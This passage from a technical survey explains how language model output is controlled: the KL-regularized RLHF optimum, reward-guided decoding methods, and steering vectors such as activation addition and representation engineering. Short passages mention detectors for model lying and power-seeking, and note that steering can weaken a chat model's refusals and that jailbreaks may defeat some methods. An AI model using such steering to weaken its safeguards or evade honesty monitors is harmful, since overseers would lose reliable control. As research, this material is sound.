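The first term is the same for every $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this short proof, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising text during decoding, reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. The last equation also shows that an imperfect model falls short of the best possible objective by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $p^*$, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes.

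### Attribute control as a special case

Now let the reward be the logarithm of an attribute model's score, $r(x) = \log p(a \mid x)$, and set $\beta = 1/\omega$. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)^{\omega}$$

GeDi applies a token-by-token version of this whole-text distribution, with length averaging and a filter added. A weaker KL penalty, meaning a smaller $\beta$, gives stronger steering. In the earlier potato example, Bayes' rule, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, made the recipe continuation 1.5 times as likely as the vegetable one. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ squares the classifier's scores and makes the recipe continuation 6.75 times as likely.

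With $\log p(a \mid x)$ as the reward, a text that certainly lacks the attribute gets a probability of zero. If the reward is instead $p(a \mid x)$ itself, with $\beta = 1$, a text that certainly has the attribute gains only a factor of $e$, about 2.7, over one that certainly lacks it.

### Why weighting each token gives a different result

Suppose a text can begin with token A or token B, and the base model gives each a probability of one half. After A, every completion has an attribute probability of 0.5. After B, half of the completions have an attribute probability of 1 and the other half have 0. A classifier that accurately predicts the finished text's attribute from its opening gives both openings 0.5.

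| With $\omega = 2$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average attribute probability, then squared | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Result of weighting the token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Attribute probability squared, then averaged | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Result under the whole-text target | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Token-level weighting leaves A and B equally likely. The whole-text target favours B because squaring rewards the excellent completions after B more than it penalises the poor ones. After B, both methods choose only good completions, so the average attribute probability of the finished texts is 0.75 with token-level weighting and 0.83 under the whole-text target.

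When $\omega = 1$, the exponent has no effect and the two results agree. FUDGE uses this setting, so it would sample from the whole-text target if its predictor were perfect and it considered the whole vocabulary. GeDi's experiments used $\omega = 30$.

An exact method weights each candidate token by the expected future weight:

$$p^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)\,\Big|\,x_{1:t}\Big]$$

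The expectation is over all the ways the base model might finish the text. There are far too many to list, so a value function is needed to estimate the expectation from the text so far alone. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* writes this value as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the expectation and computes it backwards from the end of the text.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this value from the average reward of the completions and shows that the exact value approaches the unpenalised optimum as $\beta$ shrinks. For text, that optimum is the reward of the best completion. When $\beta$ is small, a few rare completions can therefore dominate the expectation, and a sample of ordinary completions may miss them.

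### Where the connection comes from

The idea of choosing a target distribution before choosing a method appeared in controllable generation in 2020. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) let a user state requirements for the model's output as a whole, for example that every text be about sports and half mention a woman. Their target is the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from GPT-2.

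If every text must pass a yes-or-no test $b(x)$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the target distribution is $p(x)\,b(x)$, rescaled to sum to 1, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of text $x$. This removes the texts that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. If only a certain share of texts must have a feature, the target is $p(x)\exp(\lambda\,\phi(x))$, also rescaled, where $\phi(x)$ is 1 for texts with the feature and 0 for others. The fitting procedure samples texts from the base model and adjusts $\lambda$ until texts with the feature make up the required share of the weighted sample.

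The team used this on a GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. To reach 50%, the target has to make each biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to the others, which requires a $\lambda$ of about 2.5. The target has the form of the RLHF optimum, with $\phi$ as the reward and $1/\lambda$ as $\beta$. Here the user chooses the proportion and the program finds $\lambda$, whereas in RLHF the developer chooses $\beta$. An appendix to the paper makes this comparison and credits the formula $p(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ to a 2019 paper on preference training by Ziegler and colleagues.

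Korbak and colleagues then interpreted the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and RLHF approximates the updated distribution. In their appendix, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and with $\beta = 1$ the optimum is the distribution given by Bayes' rule. They argue that approximating a target distribution explains RLHF's success better than maximising reward does. They note that maximising reward alone makes text degenerate, and that the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well even though it minimises a divergence that no ordinary reward objective reproduces. In his thesis, Korbak treats RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution.

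### Controlled Decoding

This theory described whole texts. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, worked out a version for single tokens that leaves the base model frozen. They define the value $V$ of an opening as the average reward when the base model finishes the text. For each next token, they maximise the expected gain in value, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution. The optimum is

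$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(\lambda\,V(x_{1:t})\big)$$

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" calls the network that estimates $V$ a prefix scorer and offers two ways to train it. The first follows FUDGE and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix of a text. The paper proves that this method learns the right value if the training texts come from the base model. The second, CD-Q, trains the scorer so that its value for each prefix matches the expected value one token later, which is the same rule that RE-Control uses.

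This formula does not reproduce the RLHF optimum, because $V$ averages the reward rather than its exponential. In the example with A and B, suppose the bad completions after B have an attribute probability of 0.01 instead of 0, the reward is the log probability, and $\lambda = 2$. The whole-text target still gives B a probability of two thirds. But the average reward after B is very low, so Controlled Decoding chooses A 96% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts.

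They also tested a blockwise version, in which the base model writes $K$ continuations of, for example, 32 tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there. This resembles best-of-K, which reranks $K$ complete answers, but it can discard a poor answer before the model finishes it.

When the reward was response length, blockwise control of the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 with six continuations per block did about as well as best-of-50 at a similar KL divergence. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward was the log probability from a classifier trained on human preferences. Token-level control brought little improvement on this reward, while blockwise control helped substantially but did not match best-of-K. This may be partly because the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model.

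The separate scorer did make control flexible, since it worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining and let the team combine two rewards during generation. Steering only for helpfulness and harmlessness made answers longer. A length penalty stopped this but reduced the win rate. Blockwise control also worked on a model already fine-tuned with DPO, where 8 continuations gave results similar to 32 on the original model.

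### ARGS: a reward model for finished answers, applied early

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, skipped the value function. Their method takes the base model's $k$ most likely next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and scores the result with an ordinary reward model:

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w\,r\big([x_{<t}, v]\big)$$

$\mathrm{LM}$ is the base model's score for token $v$, and $w$ sets the steering strength. The main version picks the highest-scoring token, so it searches for one good answer rather than sampling from a target distribution. A second version samples in proportion to the exponential of $s(v)$, which has the familiar form of a base probability multiplied by an exponentiated reward.

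On the HH-RLHF preference data, ARGS raised the average reward of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. The same reward model was used to steer the decoding and measure the gain. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of 300 comparisons, but in only 54.33% of comparisons with top-k sampling. These figures count ties in ARGS's favour, so its advantage over top-k sampling may be negligible.

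ARGS compares more favourably with training. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and prompts from Reddit, it reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. ARGS also lets a developer change the reward model without retraining the language model.

When $w$ grew too large, the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong weighting favours short-term reward. The reward model was trained on complete answers, so its score for a partial answer may have little to do with how the answer ends. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) addresses this problem by training the reward model on partial answers, which gave better results than ARGS and Controlled Decoding. This change still does not recover the RLHF optimum. The paper proves that the resulting next-token distribution is a ratio of two different RLHF distributions, and that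 matching a single one token by token is computationally intractable.

Khanov and colleagues list PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts as earlier guided decoding methods, and write that none of them had connected decoding to alignment through a reward model. Their method, ARGS, is still used as a baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

### Approximating the target by changing activations

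Two recent methods target the same RLHF optimum but do so by changing the last activation before the token scores. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* describes one that adds random noise to this activation at every position while the model generates several complete answers. The method weights each noise sequence by the exponentiated reward of its answer, with a correction for how the noise was drawn. The weighted average becomes the centre for the next round of noise. Because the method scores only finished answers, it avoids ARGS's problem with half-sentences. Rewards rose faster per generated answer than with best-of-n and ended higher than with RE-Control.

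Entesari and colleagues state that such methods usually cannot reach the RLHF optimum, because adding one vector per position can produce only some of the possible distributions over answers. They therefore look for the closest distribution that these vectors can produce. Their penalty on a vector is half the variance of the changes it makes to the logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A vector that raises every logit equally incurs no penalty, because it doesn't affect the output. For small vectors, the penalty approximates the KL divergence for each token. In tests on Reddit prompts and programming tasks, the method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. These results again measure the reward being optimised, which may not match what people want.

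### What the shared optimum leaves open

The formula applies to any reward, whether a count of curse words or a careful model of human judgement, so the equivalence does not imply that controlling sentiment and aligning an assistant are equally difficult. Korbak and colleagues stress that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In the RLHF studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another in about 70% of comparisons and with the researchers in 63% to 77%.

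Training may also end far from the optimum. Khalifa and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to make GPT-2 write very positive text. Texts that passed a classifier got a reward of 1 and all others got 0, so the optimum keeps the passing texts' relative frequencies from GPT-2. But in 10,000 samples from the trained model, the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times. Their own method avoided this collapse but also missed its targets. It raised the share of biographies about women to about 36%, short of the 50% target.

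They investigated the cause with a simpler task. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 or so that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of these using ordinary training. The kept texts were samples from the exact target distribution, yet when the model best predicted the held-out texts, only 56% of its own texts contained the word. Further training raised the share, but the model began to memorise its examples.

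The KL penalty does not reliably protect against a faulty reward. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training early at the same divergence. It can raise the measured reward above what early stopping achieves without raising the true reward.

The reward is more likely to be wrong on unusual inputs, as any classifier is, and the exponential magnifies the error. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even exact sampling from the optimal distribution would reproduce this error.

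A fine-tuned model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt depends on how its new weights generalise, while a guided decoder's answer depends on how the second model scores the unfamiliar text. A jailbreak that defeats one may therefore fail against the other, even though both had the same target. Mudgal and colleagues' proofs concern the optimum, but they report that alignment techniques improved safety inconsistently in practice and advise extreme caution in using them for safety.

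## Steering vectors found by optimisation in a frozen model

PPLM, guided decoding and reward-guided decoding mostly steer with an outside scorer, such as a classifier or a word list. Other researchers looked for ways to steer from inside the model. One group found a single unit that controls sentiment. Another used gradient descent to find a vector that makes a frozen model write one particular sentence, and the term "steering vector" comes from this work.

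### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without sentiment labels. The model was an LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units that predicted text one byte at a time. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the units' values at the end of a review, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one of them held nearly all the information about sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

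The unit's value runs from −1 to 1 and changes as the model processes a review, with large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous". To steer the model, the researchers fixed the value at 1 or −1 at every step while it generated text. The model produced "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." at 1 and "The package received was blank and has no barcode." at −1. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes this as direct control over sentiment.

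The sentiment unit gave only imprecise control. Every negative sample contained some criticism, but some also contained praise, and one began "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They present samples as evidence of control but do not measure a success rate. The model also wrote only product reviews, where knowing the writer's opinion helps a great deal in predicting the next words. This may explain why one unit came to track sentiment, but it gives no reason to expect a unit for every other attribute.

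*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats the experiment as evidence that the unit has a causal role in generation and does not merely correlate with sentiment. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) had already described overwriting the unit to produce fake reviews with a chosen sentiment.

In symbols, fixing unit $k$ of a state $h$ at the value $s$ is

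$$h \leftarrow h + (s - h_k)\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ is a vector with 1 in position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. This adds a vector whose direction is fixed but whose length depends on the current state. A steering vector has a fixed length too, and it can point in any direction instead of along a single unit.

### A vector for one sentence in a frozen LSTM

Researchers were already using pretrained language models to encode text for other tasks. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether a frozen model could also work as a general-purpose decoder, writing out whatever sentence a vector specified. An autoencoder's decoder can do this because it is trained together with an encoder, whereas an ordinary language model receives no such vector during training.

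They trained LSTM language models on 50 million news sentences and then froze them. An LSTM carries information about the preceding text in a hidden state and a cell state. The method adds the same vector $z$ to these states at every step:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1} + z,\; x_t)$$

Here $h$ stands for both kinds of state, $x_t$ is the current token and $f_\theta$ is the model's frozen update rule. An optimiser searches for the $z$ that makes a chosen sentence most probable. The program then runs the model with $z$ to check whether it generates the sentence.

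The largest model had two layers of 1,024 units, so its hidden and cell states held 4,096 numbers in total. With a vector of that size, it reproduced 99% of the tokens correctly in 100 news sentences from outside its training data, with a BLEU score of 99.8. With a vector of 512 numbers, its BLEU score fell to 54.8. When the vector matched the size of their own states, the medium model scored 91.2 and the small model 71.3.

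The large model reproduced sentences from TED talks almost perfectly, although it had trained only on news. It could also reproduce short sequences of random tokens, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond about 25 tokens. Random text is harder because the vector has to supply more information per token, about two and a half times as much by a rough calculation. A token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary of 20,234 carries 14.3 bits. The model's perplexity on news was 48.9, so a real token carries only about 5.6 bits that the model cannot predict.

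Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, never found vectors that produced a BLEU score above 1, so the team had to use a conjugate gradient method. Each run was limited to 10,000 iterations, though most finished far sooner. In the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recalls that this method was very slow and hard to run on graphics processors, which limited its adoption.

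### The same search in GPT-2

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues repeated the search in the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For a target sentence $x$ of $T$ tokens, they looked for

$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a place in the network and fill $z$ with random numbers.
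2. Run the frozen model over the target sentence with $z$ added at that place, and record the probability of each correct next token.
3. Compute the gradient of the total log probability with respect to $z$.
4. Use Adam to move $z$ in the direction that raises this total, then return to step 2, for up to 500 rounds.
5. Give the model only a start token and the finished $z$, and take the most probable token each time.

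Step 5 is a stricter test than the search. During the search, the model always receives the correct earlier words, but in step 5 it receives its own output, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

This method uses one vector for the whole sentence and aims to generate an exact text, whereas PPLM makes a new change at every token.

The team tested 256 sentences of 5 to 128 words from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Where the vector was added mattered most. The table gives BLEU scores with the vector added at every position in the text, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

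| Place | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 33.99 |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.25 |
| Layer 0, after the feed-forward block | 97.68 |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.00 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100.00 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.04 |
| Layer 11, after the feed-forward block | 6.29 |
| Output head | 6.72 |

Adding the vector only at the first position worked almost as well, scoring 99.80 at layer 6 and 99.25 at layer 7. Information from the vector can still reach later tokens through the start token's keys and values, as with PPLM.

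Subramani and colleagues attribute the failure at the output head to the small amount of computation left above it. A more specific explanation is that a fixed vector at that point adds the same amount to a given token's score at every step, so it can make all the words of a sentence more likely but cannot put them in order. The team also suggests that methods such as DExperts, which work on the output scores, might improve by changing activations instead. This result only weakly supports that idea, because DExperts computes a new adjustment for every token.

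They suspect that the embedding fails because it holds only low-level information about words. But the score jumps to 97.68 after a single feed-forward block. In another experiment, they placed learned vectors in front of the text, like a prompt, instead of adding one to the activations. On the book sentences, one such vector gave a BLEU score of 81.7, five gave 94.3 and ten gave 98.7, with no further gain at fifty. The input can therefore encode a sentence, and the weakness at the embedding seems to come from adding the same vector to every word. Even so, it took ten prompt vectors to come close to the score of a single vector added in the middle layers.

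The team also tried smaller vectors, which a fixed random matrix expanded to 768 numbers. The BLEU score rose with vector size, from 43.43 with 192 numbers to 83.29 with 384 and 93.93 with 576. The small vectors could still reproduce short sentences but struggled with long ones.

### Do the vectors only store text?

A vector of 768 numbers takes up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits per number. A 128-word sentence takes up 896 bytes at seven one-byte characters per word. The vector is large enough to store the text of even the longest test sentences, so perfect recovery alone doesn't show that it uses anything GPT-2 has learned about language.

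To test whether the vectors were plain storage, the team compared the 64 book sentences with shuffled versions of them and with sequences of random tokens. GPT-2 recovered the book sentences best and the random tokens worst. The gap for random tokens widened when the vector was inserted only at the first position. The vectors are not plain storage, since word order affected recovery. But the test does not show that they represent meaning, because predictable text needs less information from the vector, as in the LSTM.

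There is some evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. The team compared the similarity between two sentences' vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences were. The rank correlation was 0.52, twice the 0.26 for GPT-2's averaged activations, though a model trained on related language tasks reached 0.77. Repeated searches also led to the same region. For 63 of the 64 book sentences, eight searches from different random starts all succeeded, and the averages of each sentence's eight vectors reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.4.

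Points between two vectors often decoded to sensible text. One point between the vectors for "all was hot and good" and a complaint about a "kinda blah" turkey sandwich decoded to a statement that the sandwich was "pretty darn good". Random points were less successful. The researchers drew 24 vectors from a normal distribution fitted to 4,000 real ones, and only five decoded to full sentences. The rest gave fragments such as "kitchen" and "item link". This search has no equivalent of the KL term that a variational autoencoder uses to prevent such gaps between its codes.

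### Changing sentiment with averaged vectors

The researchers then applied the difference of means that Shen and colleagues had used on autoencoder codes in 2019, this time with an optimised vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences. To rewrite a new sentence, they first had to find its own vector $z$. They then computed

$$\hat z = z + \lambda\,\big(\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{source}}\big)$$

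and let GPT-2 decode the result. The bars mark the averages for the wanted and the original sentiment, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. This is what happened to "the taste is excellent!" as they steered it towards negative sentiment:

| $\lambda$ | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the taste is excellent! |
| 1.0 | the taste is excellent! |
| 1.5 | the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter |
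| 2.0 | the taste is unpleasant. |

Smaller shifts leave the sentence unchanged because each sentence has a region of vectors that decode to it. Once the vector leaves that region, the output can change abruptly. High steering strengths often caused repeated words or lost content. At $\lambda = 2.5$, a sentence praising fresh food became "the food was produced in the past." Steering from negative to positive was more accurate and fluent than the reverse.

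On the test set, the method balanced sentiment accuracy and preserved wording about as well as the cross-aligned and denoising autoencoders. GPT-2 had not been trained on restaurant reviews, and the method remained competitive with only ten sentences per class. Methods that used techniques from unsupervised translation did much better, but they were trained on the Yelp data and evaluated on a different test set.

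The team also reports good results on a benchmark of 19 other kinds of edit, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. Those results probably overstate how well the method works. They were scored with BLEU-1, which counts matching words regardless of order and penalises short output. If the input is "the chef cooked the soup" and the correct answer is "the soup was cooked by the chef", copying the input unchanged scores 0.67. On active-to-passive edits, the method averaged 0.666, compared with 0.476 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. It used a steering strength of only 0.25, and in the paper's ten sentiment examples, twice that strength left seven sentences unchanged. Many of the method's outputs may therefore have been copies of the input.

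### How the meaning of the term changed

In the retrospective, Subramani writes that the 2022 paper coined the term "steering vector" and gives its original definition. A vector is a steering vector for a sentence under a given model only if adding it makes the model write exactly that sentence when the model always picks the most probable next token. Subramani adds in a footnote that people now commonly use steering vectors to steer towards a concept or attribute.

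The newer use of "steering vector" appeared within about a year. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2022 paper for the term but applies it to the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) likewise describes a steering vector as the direction of a concept in activation space.

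A steering vector in the original sense determines the whole text, whereas one in the current sense shifts a single property and the rest depends on the prompt. The sentiment difference from 2022 would not count as a steering vector under the original definition, because it does not correspond to a particular sentence.

### Who first steered a model towards a concept?

Subramani also claims that the 2022 work showed "for the first time" that concept steering during generation is possible. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the sentiment neuron did it in an LSTM in 2017 and PPLM steered GPT-2 towards topics and sentiments in 2019. Both results came before the GPT-2 project started, which according to the retrospective was two months before GPT-3 came out in 2020.

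*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) reports that forcing the values of selected units made GPT-2 write about birds, without any training. Steering through units was therefore not limited to the one neuron found in a model that wrote only reviews, and it did not need PPLM's attribute model or new gradients for every token. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, developed the method for many concepts. They described each concept with example sentences, ranked GPT-2's units by how well each one detected the concept, and set the best detectors to their average value on the positive examples. With 80 of 414,720 units fixed for "bird", GPT-2 continued "Once upon a time" with ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units fixed, it produced little but the word "bird".

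*LM-Debugger* (2022), which appeared a month before the steering-vector paper, came closer still. Each feed-forward block in a transformer adds up a set of fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. The tool's developers searched for vectors that promote words such as "superb" or "terrible", then switched them on for every input, without computing any gradients. In all the examples they show, GPT-2 continued Yelp reviews with the chosen sentiment.

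It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the 2022 paper may have been the first to steer a frozen transformer with the difference between two averages. The retrospective credits it with proposing "difference-of-means" steering. The subtraction itself came from earlier work on autoencoders, which the 2022 paper cites. The 2022 paper also averaged optimised vectors, whereas later methods average the activations a model produces as it processes text. *From Weights to Activations* credits the difference-of-means method to a 2023 paper by Marks and Tegmark.

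The retrospective describes steering towards positive sentiment by adding only $\lambda(\bar z_{\text{pos}} - \bar z_{\text{neg}})$, but the 2022 experiment always added this difference to a vector that already encoded a complete sentence. The results therefore show that the difference can edit a known sentence. They don't show whether it could make GPT-2 continue an arbitrary prompt with positive sentiment, which PPLM could already do.

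### One search for every sentence

The main practical limit, as Turner and colleagues point out, is that every new steering vector needs its own gradient descent. The sentiment experiment needed 200 searches to compute the difference, then another for each sentence it rewrote. Each search took up to 500 forward and backward passes through GPT-2. PPLM, which was already slow, needed at most 200 updates for a 20-token text.

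The search also needs the finished sentence as its target, a problem that faster hardware would not solve. This suits rewriting, where the user has a sentence to start from, but someone asking a question doesn't have the answer yet. In 2019, Subramani, Bowman and Cho hoped that an encoder might one day produce the right vector from a task's input. They doubted that a simple encoder would work, because the search was sensitive to the optimiser and the starting point. The 2022 paper did not include such an encoder. It also warned that the method could not guarantee the removal of toxic content and advised against using it where mistakes could cause harm.

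## Steering vectors computed from contrasting examples

In 2023, researchers found how to make steering vectors with less compute than the 2022 search used. They ran a model on contrasting texts, recorded its activations and subtracted one set from the other, which takes only forward passes. A vector made this way isn't tied to one sentence, so a developer can use it to push any answer towards a trait such as honesty.

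### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues need only two prompts. Their method, activation addition, works as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the frozen model on each prompt and record the activations entering one layer, $l$.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, position by position.
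4. Multiply the result by a steering strength $c$, typically below 15.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled difference to the activations entering layer $l$ at the first few positions, and let the model continue.

In symbols, the change at those positions is

$$h^{l} \leftarrow h^{l} + c\,\big(h^{l}_{+} - h^{l}_{-}\big)$$

The activations for "Love" include a component that any one-word prompt would produce, and subtracting the activations for "Hate" removes much of it. The change affects later tokens through the stored keys and values, as in the 2022 work.

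With this vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Such examples show the method at its best, since the team chose prompt pairs that worked and printed the most striking of three completions. The paper also lists pairs that failed.

To steer GPT-2-XL toward weddings, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" and tried the resulting vector at different layers. At layer 6, which worked best, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Layer 6 is early in the 48-layer network, although they write that the middle layers work best. The test checks only for wedding-related words, so a text that merely repeated "wedding" would pass. When GPT-3.5 judged relevance for a range of other topics, steering raised the share of relevant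 texts by only 5 to 20 percentage points, and by less for "art".

The wedding vector had few side effects in two other checks. GPT-2-XL became better at predicting web text about weddings and hardly worse at predicting other text, and its answers to factual prompts barely changed.

In a later test, models had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. Activation addition on Meta's OPT model turned 43.2% of positive reviews negative and 56.4% of negative reviews positive. FUDGE, a guided decoding method from 2021, reached 53.2% and 55.1% at similar perplexity, though probably with a different base model. Activation addition took less work to set up but did not clearly improve sentiment control.

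### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models towards true answers using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Simple classifiers that read LLaMA-7B's activations separated true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy on the questions. The two figures have different baselines, since a classifier that guesses is right half the time, but the gap suggested that the activations held information about truth that the model's answers did not reflect.

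An attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each contribute to the residual stream. The team trained one linear classifier for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. Many did no better than guessing, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. The program then steers only the 48 heads with the best classifiers:

$$x^{h} \leftarrow x^{h} + \alpha\,\sigma^{h}\,\theta^{h}$$

Here $x^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $\theta^h$ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. The factor $\sigma^h$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so $\alpha$ measures the size of the shift in standard deviations for every head. The shift is the same for every token, so a developer can also add it to the model's bias terms, which are constants among its weights. Steering then requires no extra computation while the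 model runs.

The team compared this difference of means with other directions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | True and informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The classifier's weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

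Moving along the classifier's weights is the same as taking one gradient step to raise its score, which is the simplest form of PPLM's idea. Plain subtraction worked better, possibly because a classifier may rely on any feature that separates the two groups, including features that have little influence on what the model writes.

Steering raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, both LLaMA models trained to follow instructions. Vicuna's share of true answers rose to 88.6%, while its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Increasing $\alpha$ further made models reply "I have no comment" more often.

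Steering helped less on multiple-choice questions, where Alpaca improved only from 27.8% to 31.9%. With only 5% of the questions available to learn from, steering the base model reached 43.5%, compared with 49.5% for putting examples in the prompt and 51.4% for combining the two. The direction found on TruthfulQA also raised LLaMA-7B's scores on two tests of general knowledge, by 4.7 and 1.5 points.

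### Representation engineering

Li and colleagues read activations mainly to decide where to steer. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treated reading activations as a goal in itself, alongside control. They wanted to monitor traits such as honesty and power-seeking while a model writes.

To find a direction for honesty, researchers told a chat model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another, followed each instruction with the same statement, and recorded the activations at every token of that statement. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, reversed the sign of every second difference, and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the resulting differences vary most. Without the reversal, principal component analysis would have discarded what the differences have in common, because it normally subtracts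 the average first.

The dot product of the resulting reading vector with an activation gives a score for each token. The scores correctly indicated whether the model had been instructed to be honest in over 90% of new examples. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by adding up the scores across 20 middle layers. It responded when the model lied or made up facts, but also when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the phrase "use the gun" in a harmless passage. The scores therefore seem to reflect the subject of a text as well as the model's conduct.

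They tried several ways of using such readings to control the model. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 35.9% |
| Activation addition, adapted | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 42.4% |
| Trained adapters | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 54.0% |

A reading vector is the same for every input, but a contrast vector is computed for each new input by running it under both instructions and subtracting the activations. Like PPLM's gradient, the contrast vector adapts to the text, but it needs no classifier or backward pass. Steering with it takes over three times as much computation as running the unsteered model. The adapters are small matrices trained to imitate the contrast vector's effect. They add almost no computation when the model runs, but training them changes the model, so this version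 is a form of fine-tuning.

Zou and colleagues applied the approach to emotions, social bias, single facts and memorised text. A Llama 2 model completed 89.3% of well-known quotations word for word. Subtracting a vector for memorisation cut this to between 38% and 48%, depending on the examples used to compute the vector, while the model's accuracy on historical dates fell by only one percentage point.

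To make Vicuna refuse harmful requests, adding a fixed vector for harmfulness was too blunt, because the model then refused more harmless requests too. The team instead amplified whatever the activation already indicated:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{sign}(h^{\top}v)\,v$$

The steering vector pushes an activation further towards harmfulness if it already points that way, and in the opposite direction otherwise. Under an automated attack, this raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna refused from 16% to 83%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it followed from 98% to 92%. Steering can also weaken a chat model's refusals, sometimes when the vector was meant for another purpose.

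One experiment compared five ways of finding a direction that represents how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, detected desirability most accurately, but adding it hardly changed the text. This confirms what Li and colleagues had found about classifiers, that a direction can detect a trait well without controlling it. The difference between the averages of the two groups of examples performed best across detection, steering and removal.

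### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used the same subtraction as Turner and colleagues but with hundreds of contrasting pairs. They argued that a vector from a single pair is noisy and works inconsistently across behaviours and prompts.

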